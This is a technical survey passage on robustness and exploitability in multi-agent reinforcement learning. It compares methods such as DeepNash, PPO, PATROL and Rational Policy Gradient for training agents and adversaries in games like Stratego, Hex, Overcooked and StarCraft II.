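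The changed game has a single resting point. The KL divergence from it to the current policies falls throughout step 2, so the players can't cycle. The sequence of resting points then converges to an equilibrium of the original game. Sokota and colleagues note that this theory covers continuous time (infinitely small steps), and that no equivalent proof exists for ordinary steps based on action values in games with several moves.

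DeepNash departs further from the theory. It uses a neural network, estimates the values from games of self-play, and changes the reference after a fixed number of updates whether or not the policies have settled. Perolat and colleagues also remove very unlikely actions from the policy and filter out some obvious mistakes during play.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The game has about $10^{535}$ possible states. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online platform for Stratego, which placed it third among the platform's ranked players. It won over 97% of its games overall against eight existing programs that it had not trained against.

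These are strong results for self-play without search or human data, but they don't measure worst-case performance. Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as an approximate equilibrium that is robust to exploitation, but they also say that estimating best responses during training is intractable in Stratego. Human opponents played fifty games over two weeks, so they had little chance to find a weakness and practise exploiting it. KataGo had an even better record against people and still lost to a trained adversary.

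### Do plain policy gradients do just as well?

Rudolph and colleagues (ICLR 2026) suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons because nobody had tuned it properly. Like magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet, PPO makes good actions more likely, limits the size of each update and can include a bonus for randomness. Researchers usually set this bonus lower in PPO than in magnetic mirror descent because they choose PPO's settings for single-player problems.

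They compared seven methods:

- PPO, magnetic mirror descent and phasic policy gradient (PPG), which they class as generic policy-gradient methods
- R-NaD
- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP)
- PSRO, which is based on double oracle
- ESCHER, a neural-network method based on CFR

The experiments consisted of 7,000 runs across five games, including the tuning and the reruns with fresh seeds described earlier. Each run had 10 million training steps, and together they took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

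In Liar's Dice, players roll two five-sided dice each and bid on how many dice show a given face. The other four games are standard and "abrupt" versions of Tic-Tac-Toe and 3x3 Hex, with the opponent's moves hidden. A player who tries to use an occupied cell picks another one in the standard versions and loses the turn in the abrupt versions.

To calculate exact exploitability quickly, the program represents policies in terms of sequences of a player's own actions, which takes far less memory than the whole game tree. It also computes payoffs as needed instead of storing them all. For the board games, it divides the work between processors according to the 81 possible ways to play the first two moves. Liar's Dice allows a faster method because all the chance events happen at the start and all bids are public.

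The three generic policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and did about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly in most games, though it found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex with some seeds. ESCHER was not competitive in any game.

The trained agents ranked in a similar order when they played each other. The last three columns show the average amount magnetic mirror descent won per game, with each side moving first in half of the games.

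| Game | States | Information states | Against NFSP | Against PSRO | Against ESCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

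PPO and PPG were within 0.03 of magnetic mirror descent in every game. So the exact formula of magnetic mirror descent seems to matter little with neural networks, and PPO's earlier failure was probably due to its settings.

This is the best evidence so far that a simple update rule can replace a population, because it measures exploitability exactly instead of relying on adversaries that might have missed weaknesses. But Rudolph and colleagues had predicted the outcome, and two of them had helped develop magnetic mirror descent. They set the default randomness bonus for all three policy-gradient methods to a value that had worked well for magnetic mirror descent. The other methods started from the defaults in existing software, which may have suited these games less well. They ask readers to examine the tuning for this reason, and they publish all the runs.

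### Larger games

Three of the five games have more information states than there were training steps, so the networks must have learned to play well in situations that did not come up in training. This makes the result more relevant to large games than tests in Leduc poker, where an agent encounters the same 936 situations repeatedly.

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim that the ranking will hold in no-limit poker or Stratego, which are still vastly larger than the five games they used. Four of those five games are similar to one another, and the study tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, which have dozens of successors. In preliminary runs, all seven methods were still improving after 10 million steps. Short training runs may especially disadvantage PSRO, because it trains a new best response in every round.

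The games are also too short to contain some of the weaknesses that matter in larger ones. KataGo's adversary prepared the capture of a ring for more than 100 moves, and a nine-cell board is too small for anything similar. A bonus for randomness makes an agent try more unusual moves, but random moves are very unlikely to build such a ring. For large games, the result is a good reason to include a well-tuned PPO in any comparison and then train fresh adversaries against each finished agent.

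### Learning a best response to every policy

Martin and Sandholm designed their method, ApproxED, to reduce exploitability directly. In matching pennies, the adversary has to relearn its reply whenever the agent switches from favouring heads to favouring tails. ApproxED therefore trains a function $b$ that takes the agent's whole policy as input and returns a reply to it.

The best reply in matching pennies is $y = -1$ if $x$ is positive and $y = 1$ if $x$ is negative. A smooth function such as $b(x) = -\tanh(5x)$ comes close to this. The agent then faces the payoff

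$$x\,b(x) = -x\tanh(5x),$$

which is highest at $x = 0$. Following its gradient takes the agent to the equilibrium, where it stops, because the gradient now includes how the reply changes with $x$. Huang's Stackelberg update adds the same kind of correction but calculates it from second derivatives.

Martin and Sandholm train $b$ to increase the estimated exploitability while updating all players' policies simultaneously to reduce it. A second version keeps ten candidate replies per player and updates the policies against the best of them. All ten replies learn, with larger updates for those that do better, because the other nine might never improve if only the best one learned.

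Both versions converged faster than nearly a dozen other update rules, including extragradient and optimistic updates, in games such as two-player Kuhn poker, a very small poker game. In three-player matching pennies, they converged while the other rules diverged. The comparison left out CFR and similar methods because they don't extend readily to games with continuous actions, which ApproxED is mainly meant for.

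It is unclear whether this would work for large agents. If the agent is a neural network, $b$ takes all of the network's parameters as input, and even a small robot controller has thousands. The learned reply can also miss the worst case, just as a trained adversary can. The agent might then learn policies that $b$ exploits poorly but a better adversary would exploit easily.

### Adding noise to the updates

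Kamalaruban and colleagues look for a distribution over networks instead of one best network for each player. Their algorithm uses *Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise to every gradient step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta V(\theta,\omega) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi, \qquad \omega \leftarrow \omega - \eta\,\nabla_\omega V(\theta,\omega) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi',$$

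where $\xi$ and $\xi'$ are independent random numbers from a normal distribution and $\epsilon$ sets the amount of noise. Each player takes several such steps against the opponent's current parameters, and the algorithm then moves its parameters part of the way towards a running average of the results.

The noise can move players off the points where gradient play stalls. In the game $\theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$, these points form the curve $\theta\omega = 0.5$, while the equilibrium is at zero. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that two noisy steps starting on the curve lower the expected value of $\theta\omega$. From $\theta = 1$ and $\omega = 0.5$, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the expected value falls from 0.5 to about 0.489. This proves that the players tend to leave the curve, but not that they reach the equilibrium.

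In experiments with eight simulated robots, the adversary controlled 10% of each action. Agents trained with noise generally coped better with changed mass and friction than agents trained with ordinary or extragradient updates. But Kamalaruban and colleagues gave their method an advantage by trying 24 combinations of noise settings for it and only six for each of the others, then keeping the best. A version with noise but no adversary performed about as well, so much of the benefit may come from the noise. Changing the mass and friction also doesn't measure how exploitable the agents are.

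### PATROL's guarantee

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the strongest claim, that its training method provably protects an agent against any adversary. The method trains a few pairs of policies, usually two. In each round, every policy trains with PPO against whichever stored opponent currently does best against it. After the last round, the method picks the strongest policy for each side.

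Their theorem states that the final pair $(\pi^*,\mu^*)$ satisfies

$$V(\pi,\mu^*) - \varepsilon \;\le\; V(\pi^*,\mu^*) \;\le\; V(\pi^*,\mu) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } \pi,\mu.$$

If this holds, the agent's exploitability is at most $2\varepsilon$. The theorem assumes:

- a zero-sum Markov game in which both players move simultaneously
- a limited learning rate
- a smooth, differentiable network that estimates the value of each pair of policies
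- enough games to make that estimate accurate to within $\varepsilon$, where halving $\varepsilon$ takes about four times as many games

These conditions look too weak to support the conclusion. The payoff $\theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$ is also smooth, but if every pair started at one of its stalling points, gradient updates would not move any of them. The algorithm's description also assumes that each round of PPO finds the best policy against the chosen opponent, which PPO can't guarantee.

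Guo and colleagues also argue that each update narrows the gap between what the two sides can secure. Their inequality compares the old and new policies against the same opponents, but the strongest opponent may change after the update. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that switches from rock to scissors does better against paper, but then loses to a stored opponent that plays rock. Without further conditions, their claim is better understood as a description of what successful training would achieve than as a guarantee.

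Even if the guarantee were valid, the guaranteed win rate could be low. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's policies won only 24% of its games against the other. If the two policies were an exact equilibrium, no policy for that side could guarantee a win rate above 24%.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Guo and colleagues froze the trained agents in six games, including StarCraft II and four games with simulated robots, and trained new adversaries against them. They used Gleave's method and a second attack that also rewards the adversary for changing the agent's actions. With both attacks, the adversaries generally won less often against PATROL's agents than against agents trained by three kinds of self-play, though there was little difference when four-legged robots wrestled.

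On average, adversaries trained with Gleave's attack also won less often against PATROL's agents than the opponents that had trained alongside those agents did. An exact best response would do at least as well as those opponents, so the new adversaries must have missed the worst case. Guo and colleagues take the result as confirmation of the guarantee, but it doesn't show how the agents would do against a worst-case opponent. Starting the new adversaries from the parameters of the agents' training partners would have been a harder test.

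The guarantee doesn't cover turn-based games such as Go and poker. Guo and colleagues expect a modified version of the method to still work there as a practical defence, and they leave a proof for future work.

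## What changes when the two players' interests are not opposed?

In a zero-sum game, an opponent that maximizes its own reward also minimizes the agent's. In other games, called *general-sum*, the opponent that minimizes the agent's reward may also reduce its own. A tester then has to decide which opponents the agent should withstand.

### Worst case and best response come apart

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the following game. The agent picks a row, the other player picks a column, and each cell lists the agent's payoff first.

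| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

Suppose the agent always plays A. An opponent that minimizes the agent's payoff plays E, and both players lose 1. An opponent that maximizes its own payoff plays C, and the agent gets 3.

The hostile opponent shows the most the agent could lose to anyone, and the selfish one shows how the agent does against someone who knows its policy and pursues their own interests. Neither shows how the agent would do with a sensible player who expected it to act differently. For example, a player used to opponents who play B would choose D, which earns 3 against B, but against this agent both players would get 0.

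Exploitability can't be used to compare policies in this game, because every policy has an exploitability of zero by the formula in the first section. Column E gives the agent −1 whatever it does, so −1 is the most it can guarantee, and every policy guarantees it. If the other player never chose E, the agent could guarantee 1.5 by playing A a quarter of the time.

### Partners that sabotage the task

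The problem is worst in cooperative tasks, where both players receive the same reward. An adversary trained to minimize the agent's reward learns to make the task fail. Lauffer and colleagues call this *self-sabotage*, because the adversary acts against its own interests in the underlying game.

One test uses STORM, a grid world in which two players collect colored coins and score when they meet with matching ones. Because the hostile adversary collected no coins, every agent scored zero regardless of its training, so this kind of test can't distinguish robust agents from fragile ones.

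Training against a saboteur is no longer useful. In column E, the agent gets the same payoff from A and B, so its policy gradient is zero. In STORM, an agent that had trained against a hostile adversary also scored zero with more reasonable partners.

Policies that sabotage unfamiliar partners can also be mistaken for policies with different strategies. *Adversarial diversity* trains a population in which each policy should do well with its own partner and badly with the others. In the "cramped room" of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together, these policies scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. With unfamiliar partners they just stood in front of the plate dispenser, although they seemed to have learned incompatible ways of cooking.

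An earlier remedy, CoMeDi, makes it hard for a policy to tell during training whether it is playing with its own partner. It scored 220 and 2 in the same kitchen. Lauffer and colleagues point out that a policy can sabotage a game without recognizing its partner. In one of their examples, the game has only one move and nothing to observe, so the policy cannot tell who its partner is. Switching to a worse action lowers its score with its own partner from 1 to 0.9 and with a stranger from 0 to −1, and adversarial diversity rewards the switch.

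Hiding the partner's identity may still help in longer games. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) tested this in a simple environment where leaving the area ended the episode. Its method simulates new games from states reached with both kinds of partner, and its policies left the area less often than CoMeDi's when paired with unfamiliar partners.

### How Rational Policy Gradient works

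Lauffer and colleagues allow the adversary to hurt the agent only with policies that would be a best response to some partner:

$$\min_\mu U_{\text{agent}}(\pi,\mu) \quad \text{subject to } \mu \in \operatorname{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'.$$

In the example, this rules out E, which is a bad choice against any agent, but allows C and D.

This condition is hard to build into a single training objective, so *Rational Policy Gradient* (RPG) adds a third policy, the *manipulator*, which takes the agent's place in a separate copy of the game. The adversary trains with the manipulator and learns only to maximize its own reward. The manipulator is trained to teach the adversary behavior that will hurt the real agent.

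1. Copy the adversary's parameters. Play games between this copy and the manipulator, and update the copy to increase its own reward. Repeat this for a chosen number of "lookahead" steps.
2. Play games between the updated copy and the agent.
3. Change the manipulator's parameters so that training with it would make the copy more harmful to the agent.
4. Discard the copy, and update the real adversary once to increase its own reward with the manipulator.

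If the agent is also learning, it gets the same lookahead steps and an ordinary update to increase its own reward. After training, the manipulator is no longer needed.

Step 3 needs an unusual gradient. The manipulator never plays against the agent, so its parameters affect the agent's reward only through what the adversary learns. Let $\theta$ be the adversary's parameters and $\phi$ the manipulator's. With one lookahead step of size $\alpha$,

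$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta U_{\text{adv}}(\phi,\theta), \qquad \frac{dU_{\text{agent}}(\pi,\theta')}{d\phi} = \alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 U_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial U_{\text{agent}}}{\partial\theta'}.$$

The second derivative measures how a change in the manipulator's play would alter the adversary's next update.

If we ignore column E of the payoff table, and the adversary plays D with probability $\theta$ while the manipulator plays B with probability $\phi$, the adversary's expected payoff is $(1-\theta)(2-\phi) + 3\theta\phi$. Its slope in $\theta$ is $4\phi - 2$, so the adversary moves towards D whenever the manipulator plays B more than half the time. The agent always plays A and gets $3(1-\theta')$. Its payoff changes with $\phi$ at a rate of $-12\alpha$, so the manipulator hurts the agent by playing B more often.

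The adversary trains with the manipulator but has to perform against the agent, so it might do badly only because the situation is unfamiliar, and the manipulator could exploit this. Lauffer and colleagues therefore give games with the real agent a small weight in the adversary's training, usually 0.1 to 0.15. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence. The manipulator also often needs a much higher learning rate than the adversary, 80 times as high in STORM.

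In a zero-sum game, the manipulator can imitate the agent, and the best response to the manipulator is then the agent's worst-case opponent. RPG's constraint therefore doesn't rule out that opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the players' strategies cycled when the lookahead was short, but settled on playing each move equally often when it was longer than about eight steps.

### What RPG found

Lauffer and colleagues tested RPG in small matrix games, STORM, several Overcooked kitchens and simplified versions of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. They compared it with self-play, CoMeDi and the ordinary versions of the methods that RPG modifies.

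One adversary attacked a frozen self-play agent in the cramped room. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. The agent had learned that the two cooks move around each other clockwise, but the adversary moved counterclockwise, which is sensible with a partner who does the same.

In STORM, they also tried an adversary that maximizes *regret*, which is how much better another agent does with the adversary than the tested agent does. The table gives average rewards in a version where players can't see each other's position.

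| How the agent trained | At the end of training | Hostile adversary | RPG, minimizing reward | RPG, maximizing regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a hostile adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against an RPG adversary, minimizing reward | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against an RPG adversary, maximizing regret | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

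The regret-maximizing attack cut the self-play agent's reward to 0.16, but the reward-minimizing attack exposed almost none of this weakness. A tester who ran only the reward-minimizing attack would have thought the agent was safe. Agents trained against either kind of RPG adversary did much better than the self-play agent under the regret-maximizing attack, though they scored somewhat lower than it under the reward-minimizing one.

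Adversarial diversity with RPG scored 240 in the cramped room both with its own partners and with others. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows very little real diversity. But the counterclockwise adversary did its damage in the same kitchen, so incompatible habits exist there, at least for an agent that can't adapt to its partner.

Agents trained this way also worked nearly perfectly with partners from other training methods in two of the simpler kitchens. In two more complicated ones, they did better with each other than self-play agents did. All of these partners were trained policies, and working with them is an easier test than facing a new adversary.

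RPG takes a lot of compute. Adversarial diversity roughly doubles training time because it doubles the number of agents, and RPG slows training by about another factor of three. The gradient estimates are also noisy, so training needs large batches of games. Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that the adversary ends up with a rational policy.

### Competitive games that aren't quite zero-sum

Many competitive games are close to zero-sum but penalize both players for a draw or give them small rewards during play. In StarCraft II, for example, a player may earn rewards for gathering resources, which does little harm to the opponent. An adversary that maximizes its own reward may become good at gathering resources without learning to beat the agent.

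Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, train the adversary to maximize the difference between the two players' returns:

$$\max_\mu \; U_{\text{adv}}(\pi,\mu) - U_{\text{agent}}(\pi,\mu).$$

The attacker needs to know the agent's rewards but not its observations or its network. Two value networks estimate the players' returns, and a modified PPO updates the adversary. Guo and colleagues derive a lower bound on the difference between the two returns. The bound is exact for the current policy, so an update that raises it can't make the difference smaller. This guarantee applies to exact updates, but the algorithm uses sampled games and replaces part of the bound with PPO's clipping. Bui and colleagues later showed that the objective is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning in which the reward at each step is the difference between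 the players' rewards.

In StarCraft II, the new adversary won 98% of its games, compared with 31% for one trained with Gleave's method. The gains were smaller in the robot games, where the players' rewards are closer to exact opposites. When Bui and colleagues repeated the comparison in the penalty shootout, the win rates were 80% and 48%.

The adversary also helped with retraining. An agent retrained against it avoided defeat in 89% of StarCraft games against the same adversary, compared with 4% for an agent retrained against Gleave's adversary. Neither figure comes from a new adversary trained against the retrained agent.

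Wrestling between four-legged robots shows what the objective can miss. Under the rules of that experiment, a player who falls without touching the opponent gets a draw, and Guo's adversary learned to jump to the ground. Bui and colleagues measured these results against the same agent:

| Opponent | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alongside the agent | 39% | 17% | 44% |
| Gleave's method | 10% | 31% | 59% |
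| Guo's method | 2% | 79% | 19% |

If a win is worth 1 and a loss or a draw is worth −1, the agent averages −0.62 against Guo's adversary and −0.12 against its training partner, so Guo's adversary is far more harmful. But the difference that Guo's method maximizes is −0.34 for its own adversary and −0.10 for the training partner. The method therefore seems to have missed a better policy even by its own measure. Jumping would have made sense for an adversary that only minimized the agent's reward.

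The objective is also unsuitable for fully cooperative tasks. When both players always get the same reward, the difference is zero whatever they do, so the adversary has nothing to learn from.

### When is a purely hostile adversary the right test?

A hostile adversary is realistic if the attacker's motives lie outside the game. Guo and colleagues consider a company that releases an agent and an attacker who trains against it for fun or profit. Someone who is paid to make the agent fail doesn't care about their own score, so assuming that the opponent tries to maximize their score would make the agent look safer than it is. The tester should still limit the adversary to actions a real attacker could take. If one of those actions makes every agent fail, retraining won't help and the game needs to be fixed.

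Hostile training partners can also be useful if the agent can do the task alone. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training agents to work with unfamiliar partners in six cooperative tasks. Training against purely hostile partners gave the best results in an Overcooked kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone, but the worst results of any method compared in two tasks where the players can't score without coordinating.

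Training against a hostile adversary makes an agent too cautious when cooperation is risky. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone earns nothing. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda et al., 2026) notes that the policy with the best worst case always hunts the hare. An agent with this policy gets 3 even when its partner would have hunted the stag with it and both could have had 4.

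An agent that maximizes its expected reward hunts the stag if its partner joins at least 75% of the time. A milder form of caution also makes cooperation harder. If the agent subtracts 0.2 standard deviations from each option's expected reward, its partner must join at least about 83% of the time.

RPG requires its adversary to be rational, but that adversary could still teach the agent to avoid the stag, because hunting the hare is a best response to a partner who does the same. Minimizing the agent's largest regret leads to a less cautious policy. An agent that always hunts the hare misses out on 1 with a willing partner, and one that always hunts the stag misses out on 3 with an unwilling one. The agent's largest regret is smallest when it hunts the stag a quarter of the time.

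Regret alone can still lead to sabotage, since a partner can work well with its ideal teammate and ruin the game for everyone else. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that stops for good whenever someone comes too close. Its ideal teammate keeps its distance, so the robot is a best response to that teammate and would pass Lauffer's test. ROTATE instead rewards the adversary when some partner could still get a good result with it from the situations the agent reaches. In a five-move game with a sabotage action, an adversary that maximized regret from the start of the game was almost certain to choose sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's adversary almost never chose it.

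Another option is to let the adversary choose only among partners that a generative model of cooperative play can produce. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) reports that agents trained this way cooperated significantly better with people in Overcooked than agents trained with five other methods. This approach keeps the partners realistic, but the adversary can't find a weakness that only a partner the model can't produce would expose.

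How cooperative the adversary should be seems to depend on the task. Wang and colleagues varied how much weight ROTATE gives to keeping a good result possible. In one Overcooked kitchen, agents worked best with unfamiliar partners when the weight was moderate, but in an apple-collecting game, higher weights gave better results.
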